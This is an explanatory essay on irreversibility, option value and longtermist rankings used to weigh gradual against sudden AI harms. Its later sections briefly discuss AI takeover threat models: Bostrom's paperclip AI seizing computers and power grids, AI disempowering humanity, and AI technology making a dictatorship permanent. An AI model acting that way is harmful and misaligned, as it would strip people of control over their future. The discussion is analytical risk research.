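# Irreversibility and lock-in as criteria for weighing gradual against sudden AI harms

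## What makes a harm irreversible, and why that could set priorities

Risk analysts call a harm irreversible when people cannot undo it. Lock-in is a related concept, the point after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for some feature of a society. Environmental policy has relied on irreversibility for decades. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that scientific uncertainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against "threats of serious or irreversible damage", and the US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss any irreversible commitment of resources that a project would involve. Both concepts now appear in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), where the harms people fear would unfold at very different speeds. An AI-assisted cyberattack could black out a region overnight, while a gradual transfer of decisions from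 people to machines might take decades and involve no identifiable moment of failure.

Money, staff and political attention are limited, so societies need a rule for choosing which of these harms to guard against most. One rule is to give priority to the harms that nobody could put right afterwards. Ranking harms only by speed or size ignores whether there will be a second chance. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey written as a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie (2025) report the main reason that some researchers give for this rule. People learn to build safeguards from their failures, but after an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) nobody would be in a position to learn. Grey and Segerie add that people still disagree about how much attention this should draw away from the harms that AI is causing today.

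### Speed, size, recoverability and distribution

The rule only makes sense if it separates recoverability from a harm's speed, size and distribution. Recoverability is the chance that a particular person, institution or civilisation regains what it lost. Speed is the time between the first effects and the full damage. Size is how many people suffer, and how badly. Distribution is who suffers, and in particular whether they were already badly off.

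Size and recoverability are the easiest properties of a harm to confuse. Grey and Segerie arrange AI risks on one scale of severity, from harms to individuals and localities, through "catastrophic" risks that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population, up to existential ones. On that scale, harms get bigger and then, at the top, become permanent. But their own historical examples show that societies can recover from very large harms. The Black Death killed a third of Europe and the influenza of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million people, and in both cases the societies recovered. Very small harms can also be irreversible. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but doesn't call for a policy.

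Sunstein insists that the distribution of benefits and burdens also needs its own analysis. Precautions that keep society's options open may fall hardest on the poorest people. For example, some risks of genetic engineering are irreversible, but its benefits would probably go mostly to poor countries, so strict precautions against those risks could hurt the people who have the least.

Harms can be placed on a grid by speed and recoverability. The examples below adapt risks from Grey and Segerie, who sort them by cause and severity rather than pace.

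| | Society can recover | Society cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | A faulty AI system disables a city's traffic management for a day | A pathogen designed with AI kills everyone within months |
| **Gradual** | Biased lending software turns away sound applicants for years, until banks replace it | AI surveillance strengthens a regime over decades, until nobody can remove it |

Ranking harms by speed puts the top row first, while ranking them by recoverability puts the right-hand column first and treats the pathogen and the regime as the same sort of problem, even though one acts faster. The columns describe society as a whole, so they can miss permanent harm to individuals. A person turned away by the lending software may have lost a home for good, even if the bank has since fixed everything.

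### Restoring what, for whom, at what cost and by when

Irreversibility can help set priorities only if it applies to some harms and not others. In a trivial sense, every event is irreversible because time runs one way. Sunstein gives the example of a man who plays tennis for an afternoon when he might have worked, and who cannot get that afternoon back. In *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, Pols and Romijn (2017) raise the opposite problem. Given enough time, energy and money, people could in principle undo the effects of almost any change, so in another sense hardly anything is irreversible.

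Researchers often call a change irreversible without defining the term. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, found 91 scientific articles in which irreversibility or reversibility was important to the argument. In 74.7% of them, the researchers never defined the term, and in 27.5% they nonetheless warned against an outcome or signalled urgency. The word has rhetorical force beyond its descriptive content, which is a reason for suspicion when it appears in a debate about priorities.

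Irreversibility is hard to define partly because the term comes from several fields. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asks what each applies to and whether it only describes or also evaluates. In physics, irreversibility is a neutral property of processes, but in policy the term nearly always implies that something valuable has been lost.

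A workable definition for comparing AI harms is that a harm is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state, or one as good, with feasible expense and effort within a stated time. Anyone applying this definition has to specify the details of each part.

Whether a harm counts as irreversible depends partly on the length of time against which recovery is measured. Buhr and colleagues reproduce two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel's fifth assessment report called a disturbed state irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the disturbance took to arrive. Its sixth compared recovery with "the time scale of interest" instead. Suppose a records system collapses in a day and takes a year to rebuild, while a court system decays over fifty years and takes another fifty to repair. The older definition counts only the loss of the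 records system as irreversible, while the newer one, for someone who cares about the next ten years, counts only the decay of the courts. The older definition makes sudden harms look irreversible just because they were sudden, so weighing them fairly against gradual harms requires the newer one, with the period stated.

Choosing the period, though, is a moral and political decision. Buhr and colleagues discuss two influential studies of climate tipping points that distinguish a "political" horizon of under a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A dictatorship that lasts 150 years is irreversible on the political horizon but temporary on the ethical one. Buhr and colleagues want the horizon to be chosen through democratic deliberation, since whoever picks it also decides whose losses count as permanent.

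Pols and Romijn argue that a change is always reversible or irreversible *for* some party, depending on that party's capacities, values and resources. If a village loses its fertile soil, it doesn't help the villagers that geological processes will eventually replace it. A national government may be able to repair damage that the village cannot, so the same erosion can be irreversible for the village and reversible for the government. Pols and Romijn also point out an awkward consequence of this view. A community that suffers a lasting financial loss can afford fewer repairs afterward, so a later harm that it could once have recovered from becomes irreversible, even though the harm itself is no larger.

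The phrase "or one as good" leaves open the hardest question, which is what counts as an adequate substitute. Pols and Romijn observe that if someone breaks your escargot tongs and buys you new ones, you have not, strictly speaking, got your tongs back, but you have no complaint. A community that loses an ancestral burial ground and receives a new plot does have a complaint. Sunstein treats losses like the burial ground as a separate conception of irreversibility, because what is lost is unique and people do not value it on the same scale as money. He notes that being unique does not make something infinitely valuable, since people trade off such goods all the time and will pay only so much to protect a species or a friendship. In a later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein adds that outsiders may never know whether what they offered in return was enough.

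An irreversible change can be good, and Pols and Romijn cite education as an example. On Sunstein's account, irreversibility amplifies a harm that is serious on other grounds. The size of the harm still matters, so a tiny harm that lasts forever may deserve less attention than a very large one that lasts ten years.

### Cannot, cannot afford to, will not

People fail to reverse harms for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on which reason applies.

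Some harms are physically impossible to reverse. Nobody can bring back the dead or, at present, an extinct species, so such harms can only be prevented.

More often, reversal is possible but prohibitively expensive. Sunstein treats reversibility in such cases as a matter of degree, where others draw a sharp line. Developers can usually return built-up land to something like its old condition at some price, and whether that price is too high is partly a decision. Buhr and colleagues argue that calling damage to an ecosystem "irreversible" may mean that the people involved have decided the effects are too costly to reverse, and that public support matters as much as engineering. Those who would have to pay for a repair have a reason to describe the damage as permanent. But costs can fall, and planners can lower them in advance. Pols and Romijn recommend that policymakers who cannot avoid a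 harm at least make it more reversible by shortening it, reducing the cost of undoing it, or providing a substitute.

In the remaining cases, somebody could reverse the harm but will not. Pols and Romijn take their account of these cases from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, whose main example was the global clothing industry. The workers who would gain most from changing the industry lack the power to do so, and those with the power have the strongest incentive to leave it alone. The regime in the bottom right of the grid is one of these cases. Its rulers could restore free elections next week at a modest cost for a state, but the loss is still irreversible for the people they rule. Asking only whether reversal is technically feasible would miss this case, which is a good argument for also asking for whom a harm is irreversible.

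A harm can persist this way even if nobody profits from it. In 1989 Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, decided a case about an agency that had gone ahead with a project without properly studying its environmental effects. As Sunstein recounts it, Breyer was worried about the psychology of administrators, who rarely tear down what they have nearly finished building, so a late study will have little effect whatever it contains. In such a case, the point of no return comes when people stop being willing to reconsider, well before any damage to the land.

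### Why a choice that stays open is worth paying for

Economists argue that irreversibility changes the right decision even when the possible harm stays the same. This goes further than the discussion so far, in which irreversibility looks like one of several features that make a harm worse.

The classic statement of this idea is Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In Sunstein's retelling of their example, officials must decide whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging before they know what the forest is worth. If they preserve it, they can still log it later, but logging it ends the choice. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision should be reduced to reflect the options it destroys. Henry published the same idea in the same year. The value of keeping a choice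 open until more is known is called option value, or quasi-option value in environmental economics, where "option value" also has other meanings.

For example, a developer can deploy an AI system now or wait to learn its later effects. Deploying now yields 10 in the first period. In the second period, the system will either yield another 20 or cause a loss of 30, with equal chance, and by then everyone will know which.

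| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, withdrawal possible | 10 + ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 | 20 |
| Deploy now, withdrawal impossible | 10 + ½ × 20 − ½ × 30 | 5 |
| Wait, then deploy only if it is safe | 0 + ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 | 10 |

If the developer can withdraw the system when it turns out badly, deploying now is best, with a value of 20 compared with 10 for waiting. If the developer can't withdraw it, waiting is best, with a value of 10 compared with 5 for deploying now. The two cases involve the same system, the same odds and the same size of possible harm, and differ only in whether the developer can withdraw the system.

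A conventional cost-benefit test would miss this, because it would compare irrevocable deployment, with an expected value of 5, only with never deploying, worth 0, and approve it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its handbook on cost-benefit analysis, defines quasi-option value as the gain from waiting over the better of the two immediate commitments. Here waiting is worth 10 and the better commitment is worth 5, so the quasi-option value is 5. The calculation uses expected values throughout, so it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

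When deployment is irrevocable, a project passes the conventional test if its chance of a good outcome is above 40%. Once waiting is an option, that chance has to exceed two thirds. A developer should hold back projects that fall between those figures, even though they pass the conventional test.

Withdrawal may also be possible but costly. Deploying now remains the better choice if withdrawal costs less than 20, and waiting is better if it costs more. The argument is therefore compatible with Sunstein's continuum. But the continuum does mean that asking whether the developer can withdraw a system is too crude, and that withdrawal has to include repair. Pols and Romijn studied biofuel companies that acquired land in Tanzania during a short investment boom. Production was short-lived, but many of the effects on local people showed signs of persisting, and the study warns against assuming that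 a community returns to its old condition once the investor leaves. The effects of an AI system might persist in the same way after it is switched off.

The OECD sets out three conditions for the argument: uncertainty, irreversibility, and a prospect of learning something by waiting. People tend to forget the last one. If the developer in the example knew no more in the second period than in the first, deploying then would have an expected value of −5. The developer would never do it, so waiting would be worth nothing. Deploying at once, worth 5, would be the better choice, even though the harm is as irreversible as before.

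Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher's model assumes information arrives over time, whether or not anyone develops the land. That is reasonable for a forest that botanists can study while it stands. It is much less obviously true of an AI product whose worst effects come from how millions of people come to rely on it, because those effects may not exist until the product is in use.

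The developer can partly avoid this problem by starting small, which Pols and Romijn also suggest. Suppose it deploys irrevocably at a tenth of the scale, with a tenth of the gains and losses, and the trial reveals whether full deployment would be a gain or a loss. The developer earns 1 at first, then either gains 20 from full deployment or loses 3, for an expected value of 9.5. That is nearly as good as learning by waiting and far better than committing at full scale. But starting small doesn't work for harms that appear only at full scale, as many gradual harms may.

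Speed matters because a gradual harm usually leaves more time to learn about it, which favours watching it over rushing to prevent it. But the extra time doesn't help if the evidence arrives after the harm has become irreversible, which can happen with a harm that takes thirty years as well as with one that takes a day.

The OECD collected thin and mixed evidence on the size of option value, the premium for flexibility, and it does not justify assuming that option value will outweigh everything else. In a study of Costa Rican forests, uncertainty justified more conservation, but option value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuation right. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, giving up a chance to learn more accounted for over 75% of what respondents would pay for their options to improve the water, but only 158 people responded.

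### Precaution can be irreversible too

Pols and Romijn propose that governments should never adopt a policy they expect to cause irreversible social harm. But they count a setback as a harm only if it is wrongful, so a community's informed consent, or the need to dismantle an unjust system, can justify a permanent loss. Most of the argument will then be about whether the loss is justified, with irreversibility only raising the standard of proof.

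Sunstein's deeper objection applies to any rule of this kind. Precaution has irreversible effects of its own, so policymakers face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Limits on fossil fuels may push a country towards nuclear power, which carries permanent risks. Companies that install equipment to cut emissions cannot get the money back if the threat proves smaller than expected. American courts faced a similar problem when environmental groups asked them to halt work on logging roads, because stopping the work could also stop foresters from removing diseased trees, and the infection might then spread through national forests.

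With AI the forgone benefits can be as final as the harms. If a regulator holds back a diagnostic system that works, the patients whom it would have saved stay dead. The worked example already charges waiting for one permanent loss, the 10 that nobody earns in the first period. Delay could cost more than that. If it also shrinks the later gain for good, from 20 to anything under 10, deploying now becomes the better choice again, with the danger as irreversible as ever. (A gain of 8, say, makes waiting worth 4. Deploying now is still worth 5, because those who go early keep the full 20.)

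Economists have disagreed about whether irreversibility favours early action on climate change. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner defended early cuts in emissions as the purchase of an option, since greenhouse gases build up in the atmosphere and are practically impossible to remove. Others used the same theory to argue for smaller investments, because the spending was irreversible too. Fisher himself, a quarter of a century after the redwood paper, wrote that in the abstract it was unclear whether the theory favoured acting sooner or later. Future generations will probably be richer and know more, so perhaps they should deal with the problem, but waiting may leave them with fewer ways to do so. Sunstein favoured greater investment in cutting emissions after judging how likely and how large the losses were on each side, because the irreversibility of some losses could not settle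 the question.

He adds the complication that people sometimes want less flexibility, which matters especially for lock-in. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew what he would choose once he heard the Sirens, and a constitution binds later majorities for much the same reason. A society that distrusts its own future decisions, or those of whoever may come to power, may see closing off an option as a benefit.

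## How longtermists rank catastrophes short of extinction

Option value gives people a reason to avoid irreversible choices while they still have something to learn. Longtermists have another reason, because they consider effects on the far future a key moral priority. A permanent loss harms every later generation, and there could be a great many of them, so longtermists rank it as worse than a much larger loss that people will eventually repair.

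Most longtermists start from a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit made near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the 99% war was greater, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

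His answer depends on future lives, because the number of deaths can't explain it. With eight billion people alive, the 99% war kills about 7.9 billion, and killing everyone adds only 80 million. But 80 million survivors could rebuild, and the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, so their descendants could vastly outnumber everyone who has ever lived. The total war prevents all those lives. Matthew Rendall, in a paper on the badness of extinction, cites one estimate that this loss makes the total war "something like a million times worse".

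The argument depends on the survivors rebuilding. If they never did, the two wars would be much closer in value. It also depends on counting the absence of future people as a loss. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that this follows naturally if the goodness of a world is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, but less clearly if goodness depends on how particular people are affected. Views that give much more weight to suffering than to happiness may not support it either.

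Greaves adds that people who reject Parfit's conclusion will probably still count a totalitarian takeover enabled by technology as an existential catastrophe. That makes sense, because a lasting dictatorship harms people who will actually exist. So the case for worrying about permanence does not depend entirely on how bad extinction is.

### Extinction, collapse and dystopia

In a 2013 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four classes based on whether humanity reaches "technological maturity", meaning productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible levels. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, uses three classes that match Bostrom's only roughly. Ord's classes depend on what has become locked in: "a world without humans", a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation is intact but terrible.

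| Bostrom's class | What happens | Nearest class in Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Extinction |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Unrecoverable collapse, or dystopia if civilisation stays intact |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a bad form that nobody can put right | Unrecoverable dystopia |
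| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then ruins them for good | Any of the three, at a later date |

This table excludes disasters from which civilisation recovers, however severe. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of what might cause extinction, distinguishes existential risks from global catastrophic risks, a looser category for serious damage to human well-being, and recoverable disasters belong in the looser category. Parfit's 99% war is a global catastrophe if the survivors rebuild. If they live at subsistence level forever, it is permanent stagnation for Bostrom and unrecoverable collapse for Ord, although the war killed the same number of people. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord described such a collapse, in which the catastrophe also ruins the environment so that nobody can rebuild.

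Speed plays no formal part in either scheme. Greaves's examples of existential catastrophes without extinction include a nuclear war that leaves a small population at subsistence level, but also climate change that permanently reduces how many people the Earth can support. (The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh objects that Ord's framing nonetheless favours decisive events.)

Some critics think the line is in the wrong place. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, asks why Bostrom's scheme does not treat genocide as an existential threat. Those who commit genocide want to remake the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human, which arguably fits Bostrom's own definition. One can reply that humanity as a whole has recovered from genocides. But that reply only works because the scheme measures recoverability for humanity and not for the people whom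 the perpetrators tried to destroy, and this is a choice that needs defending. (There are further moral objections on behalf of people alive now.)

### A small loss that lasts

To illustrate the longtermist ranking, suppose a harm causes the same loss every year it lasts and has the same chance, *p*, of ending each year. The probability that it is still there after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Adding up those probabilities over all years gives an average duration of 1/*p* years, so the expected total loss is the yearly loss divided by *p*.

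| Harm | Loss per year | Yearly chance of ending | Average duration | Expected total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 50 | 10% | 10 years | 500 |
| Gradual, hard to end | 2 | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 2,000 |
| Gradual, easier to end | 2 | 1% | 100 years | 200 |

Suppose a sudden harm does 50 units of damage a year for 10 years on average, and a gradual harm does 2 units a year until it ends. If the gradual harm has a 0.1% chance of ending each year, it does four times as much damage overall as the sudden harm. If that chance is 1%, the sudden harm does more. The two are equally bad at 0.4%, where the gradual harm lasts 250 years on average and each does 500 units of damage.

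These figures count losses in the distant future in full. Someone who counts only the next hundred years would rank the sudden harm first, because a loss of 2 a year, even if permanent, adds up to at most 200 in a century and would take 250 years to match the sudden harm. The longtermist ranking therefore depends on a long time horizon as well as on recoverability, and the choice of horizon is political, as Buhr and colleagues argued about environmental damage.

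The more serious difficulty is estimating the yearly chance that a gradual harm ends, because experience helps very little. A harm with a 1% yearly chance of ending would last at least fifty years 61% of the time, and one with a 0.1% chance would do so 95% of the time. Seeing a harm last fifty years therefore favours the lower chance by less than 1.6 to 1, even though the two chances imply totals of 200 and 2,000. Telling them apart sooner requires a theory of why the harm persists, including who benefits from it and what could dislodge them.

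When it is uncertain how long a gradual harm will persist, its expected loss is the average of the totals under each possible rate, weighted by how likely each rate is. If the two rates are equally likely, the expected loss is 1,100, which puts the gradual harm first. Averaging the rates instead gives 0.55% and a total of about 364, which wrongly puts the sudden harm first. The gradual harm comes first whenever the 0.1% rate has more than a one in six chance of being right, so a person can think that a gradual harm will probably end fairly soon and still have good reason to give it priority.

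The model also oversimplifies in a way that matters for AI, by assuming that the yearly chance of a harm ending stays constant. That chance may fall over time, because rulers who survive their first decade may use it to make themselves harder to remove. It can also rise if repair becomes cheaper or the people who profit from the harm lose power.

### Permanence that nobody can see

If an existential catastrophe is an event that actually destroys most of the future's value, nobody can be certain that one has occurred. Greaves imagines a global totalitarian takeover that looks permanent. Observers would naturally call it an existential catastrophe, but the dictatorship might still turn out to be short-lived, and then they would be wrong.

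Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that removes a large fraction of the future's *expected* value, and she allows that "large" could reasonably mean 50% or 90%. This definition makes permanence a matter of probability. Suppose a takeover leaves a 20% chance of complete recovery and otherwise destroys everything of value. It removes 80% of the expected value, so it counts as an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% one. The exact threshold doesn't matter for setting priorities, because the expected loss is the same under either.

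Her example "Secret lock-in" exposes a deeper problem. A dictatorship takes over the world and most people's lives become grim. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But an AI technology makes the regime's rule permanent, and only its inner circle knows this. The rest of humanity may rationally go on hoping until the end of its history.

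The catastrophe surely happened when the dictators took over. Yet if we measure expected value by the evidence ordinary people have, some of the loss appears only when they discover the truth, as if the discovery were itself a catastrophe. Greaves considers two ways to avoid this. One is to ask what an event would *cause*, not what it would reveal, since learning about a lock-in does not create it. The other is to use the kind of objective chance people mean when they discuss political events, as when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even. On this approach, the chance of recovery can be close to zero while everybody believes recovery is likely.

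The regime in "Secret lock-in" has every reason to encourage public confidence in recovery, so for anyone ranking AI harms, that confidence is poor evidence that recovery is possible.

### Permanent endings without a catastrophe

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) proposes a way of keeping these probabilities separate. It considers three permanent outcomes: human extinction, the collapse of civilisation, and the loss of human influence over where civilisation is going. People could be numerous and prosperous in the last outcome, so it doesn't fit neatly into Ord's category of dystopia.

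Their accounting splits the chance of reaching any of these outcomes into two parts:

*chance of a permanent ending = (chance of a catastrophe × chance of no recovery given the catastrophe) + chance of a permanent ending without any catastrophe*

"Recovery" here means avoiding all three outcomes, either by preserving what matters during the catastrophe or by restoring it later. Humanity would not count as having recovered if it survived but permanently lost control of its future.

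Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe and a 95% chance of recovering from it. The risk of permanent harm from a catastrophe is then 0.5%. If there is also a 1% chance that people gradually and permanently lose their influence without any catastrophe, the total permanent risk is 1.5%, and planners who looked only for catastrophes would miss two thirds of it.

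The formula is only an identity from probability theory. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate any of its terms, and they say that it does not demonstrate a causal route to any of the outcomes. It also can't show that the gradual branch is large, but it does show that leaving the branch out amounts to assuming its probability is zero, which is a strong claim that needs an argument.

Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that recoverability can mislead when used as a score, because a good safeguard can make the remaining catastrophes look less recoverable. Suppose a safeguard prevents mostly minor catastrophes, so that the chance of a catastrophe falls from 10% to 2% while the chance of an unrecoverable one falls from 0.5% to 0.4%. The chance of recovering from a catastrophe then drops from 95% to 80%, even though everyone is safer because both kinds of catastrophe are less likely. Policies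 should therefore be compared by how much they reduce the combined risk, not by the recovery rate alone.

Longtermists also require strong evidence that the damage would be permanent. A society's failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that it never will. Anyone who claims it never will must explain why every realistic path to recovery would stay closed. This is a heavy burden for people who warn about gradual AI harms, but it also applies to those who warn of a sudden collapse. Showing that AI could wreck the world's institutions doesn't show that the survivors could never rebuild them.

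### Whether anything but extinction lasts

Many longtermists doubt that gradual harms can last long enough to matter to the long-term future. They think the effects of most actions "wash out" over time, as wars, inventions and new generations undo or replace what earlier people did. Extinction is the exception because it leaves nobody to reverse it. If they are right, the permanence criterion gives priority to preventing extinction and hardly any to preventing bad institutions or values.

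The philosopher William MacAskill, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, replied to this objection in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (August 2025). The paper first questions whether extinction is as special as it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually develop a civilisation. Even if nothing on Earth did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos at around 50%. Together these figures leave about a one in four chance that our region stays empty. For someone who expects the replacements to be as good as we are, this makes preventing human extinction worth about 75% less than it first appeared.

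There is little evidence for either probability, and MacAskill presents them as his own judgements. Neither is evidence that bad institutions last. But they weaken the contrast on which the wash-out view depends. If another civilisation would probably take our place, preventing extinction mostly changes *who* lives in the future, and its value depends on how the two populated futures compare.

MacAskill then turns to AI takeover. An AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of its own, so the future would not be empty. (Greaves likewise notes that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, if the successors' lives go well enough.) Anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad for the long term is therefore judging that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill argues that if we can make that judgement,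 there is no strong reason to say we can't judge, for instance, whether a future dominated by the United States would be better or worse than one dominated by China.

A defender of the wash-out view could answer that all human futures are much more like each other than like an AI future. MacAskill replies that human futures which are equally easy to imagine probably differ enormously in value. The disagreement depends on whether he is right. His argument works well against people who rank AI takeover among their top concerns but dismiss other changes to the quality of the future. It is less effective against someone who consistently cares only about whether the universe contains any civilisation.

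MacAskill still has to show that something other than extinction can last. The relevant effects must depend on events that could easily have gone otherwise, persist for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime, and change how valuable we should expect the future to be. He compares the constant change in societies so far to a roulette ball, which moves wildly until it settles in one slot. He thinks AI-enforced institutions, the end of ageing and the settlement of space could bring human history to a similar stop.

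MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or disempowerment by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average. A fall of a third would narrow the typical spread by about 18%, so much would still be undecided in 2100. The figure is his opinion and doesn't come from a model. A narrower range could also be a range of good futures, so giving priority to a particular lock-in requires showing that it makes the future worse on average. MacAskill argues this most directly for a global dictator, on the grounds that people who seize that much power are more likely to be sadistic or psychopathic.

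### Changing the trajectory

In his 2013 doctoral thesis, the philosopher Nick Beckstead gave longtermists a way to discuss lasting effects smaller than extinction. He wrote about changes to the world's development trajectory, the path along which its value rises and falls over time. Extinction ends the path, but other changes can shift it slightly up or down for a very long time. Even a small shift can matter a great deal if it lasts. Making every future year 1% better is worth about as much as reducing the risk of immediate extinction by one percentage point, because each adds about 1% of the future's value.

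In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses a similar calculation to argue that longtermists focus too much on survival. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that if it survives, the future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. The expected value is then 8% of the best feasible future. Making survival certain raises that to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the surviving future as good as feasible, with the same chance of survival, raises it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. Raising the surviving future's quality from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk to survival.

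The result is very sensitive to the 10% figure. If we expected a surviving future to be 90% as good as possible, survival would be worth 18 points and quality only 8. The calculation also compares complete solutions to two problems, and nobody knows how to bring about the best feasible future. MacAskill regards this difficulty as the strongest argument against his position, so despite the ratio of 36 to 1, he claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. That claim is still enough to reject the view that preventing extinction must always come first.

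### Doubts about persistence and about the size of the future

The wash-out objection also has a mathematical version. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, asks whether longtermist projects still look best given that it is harder to make a predictable difference further into the future. In an example retold in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, somebody can spend $1 million either on public health in the developing world, which should add 10,000 years of healthy life, or on pandemic research that might prevent an existential catastrophe.

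The research does lasting good only if nothing else cancels its effect. Tarsney calls anything that could cancel it an exogenous nullifying event. For example, an unrelated catastrophe might later kill everyone the research had saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place, a possibility MacAskill also raises. Tarsney's model multiplies the value of civilisation at each time by the probability that no such event has yet happened, then adds up the results. When the value stays constant, the total is the yearly value divided by the yearly chance of such an event, as in the table of sudden and gradual harms. If civilisation keeps growing, the distant future counts for more and the case for longtermism is stronger.

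In a talk about the paper, Tarsney described longtermism as "mostly robust" to this challenge, but on some plausible views of the world, the result depends on tiny probabilities of astronomically large payoffs. Rankings of gradual harms can depend on small probabilities in the same way. Suppose we are 99% sure that a harm that does 2 units of damage a year has a 1% yearly chance of ending, but think there is a 1% chance that the true rate is 0.001%, so that it would last 100,000 years on average. The likely case contributes 198 units to the expected loss and the unlikely one contributes 2,000. We would then rank the harm above the sudden one entirely because of a possibility we consider very improbable.

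Philosophers call such reasoning Pascalian, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is worth betting on. Some longtermists accept it. MacAskill gives a less demanding reply, that events with lasting effects are fairly likely within our lifetimes. This helps in deciding what governments or a whole society should worry about, but much less in judging a single donation or research project, whose chance of changing the outcome could be tiny even if the lock-in is quite likely.

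David Thorstad objects to how longtermists calculate what is at stake. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that leading estimates of the value of preventing existential catastrophe are far too high, perhaps by enough to undermine the case for making it a priority. A later version appeared in the journal *Ethics* in 2024.

People today can mostly affect the risk in their own period, so it is a mistake to work with the total risk over humanity's whole future. That total is extremely hard to change. To have a 1% chance of surviving another 10,000 centuries, humanity would need to keep the risk below about 0.05% in every century. To claim that a project would raise that chance by one percentage point is to claim that it would control the risk across thousands of generations.

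Another mistake is to ignore the risks that remain after a project succeeds. Suppose the risk of extinction from all sources is 10% a century and stays there. Humanity can then expect nine more full centuries on average. If people eliminated the entire risk for this century, the average would rise to ten. The extra century is a huge benefit by ordinary standards, but it is far less than the hundreds of millions of years in Parfit's argument. Finally, Thorstad objects that longtermists neglect how populations actually change and assume that the future will contain about as many people as it could support.

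Background risk also weakens the case for prioritising gradual harms, because a bad regime ends if its civilisation does. The gradual harm with a 0.1% yearly chance of ending had a total of 2,000, well above the sudden harm. It loses that lead if there is also a yearly chance of about 0.3% that an unrelated event wipes out civilisation. That is a risk of about 27% a century, so only a rather pessimistic person would reverse the ranking for this reason. But longtermists who want to emphasise the dangers of the coming centuries should recognise that those dangers make lasting harms less important.

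*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, maintains that existential risks remain a priority and cites an estimate that 10⁵² people could live in the future. Defenders can also point out that the risk may not stay high. Suppose there is a 1% chance that, after this century, it falls permanently to one in a million per century. If it did, humanity would last about a million centuries. Eliminating a 10% risk this century would therefore be worth at least 1,000 centuries in expectation, a thousand times its value under constant risk. The arithmetic is correct, but nearly all of the expected value comes from a 1% possibility, which brings back Tarsney's worry.

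A civilisation with a one in a million chance of dying out each century would have to be extraordinarily stable, and some of what made it stable, such as preventing war and dangerous inventions, could also protect whoever was in charge. Bad rulers or values might therefore become locked in during the same long, safe future that makes extinction such a great loss.

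## Accumulated AI disruptions that end in collapse

Ord and Bostrom don't classify risks by speed, but discussion of AI has mostly focused on sudden disasters. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that everyday AI harms, each small enough for society to survive, could also add up until society collapses permanently.

### Two routes to collapse

Kasirzadeh uses the term "decisive hypothesis" for the familiar view that an artificial superintelligence (an AI more capable than people) abruptly causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. In Bostrom's example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips takes over computers, factories and power grids to make more paperclips, and each system it takes over makes it harder to stop.

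Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions over a long period, and together these wear down society's resilience, its ability to absorb a shock and recover. Eventually a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this with greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together may change the climate irreversibly. She allows for local recoveries along the way, as long as society becomes more fragile overall.

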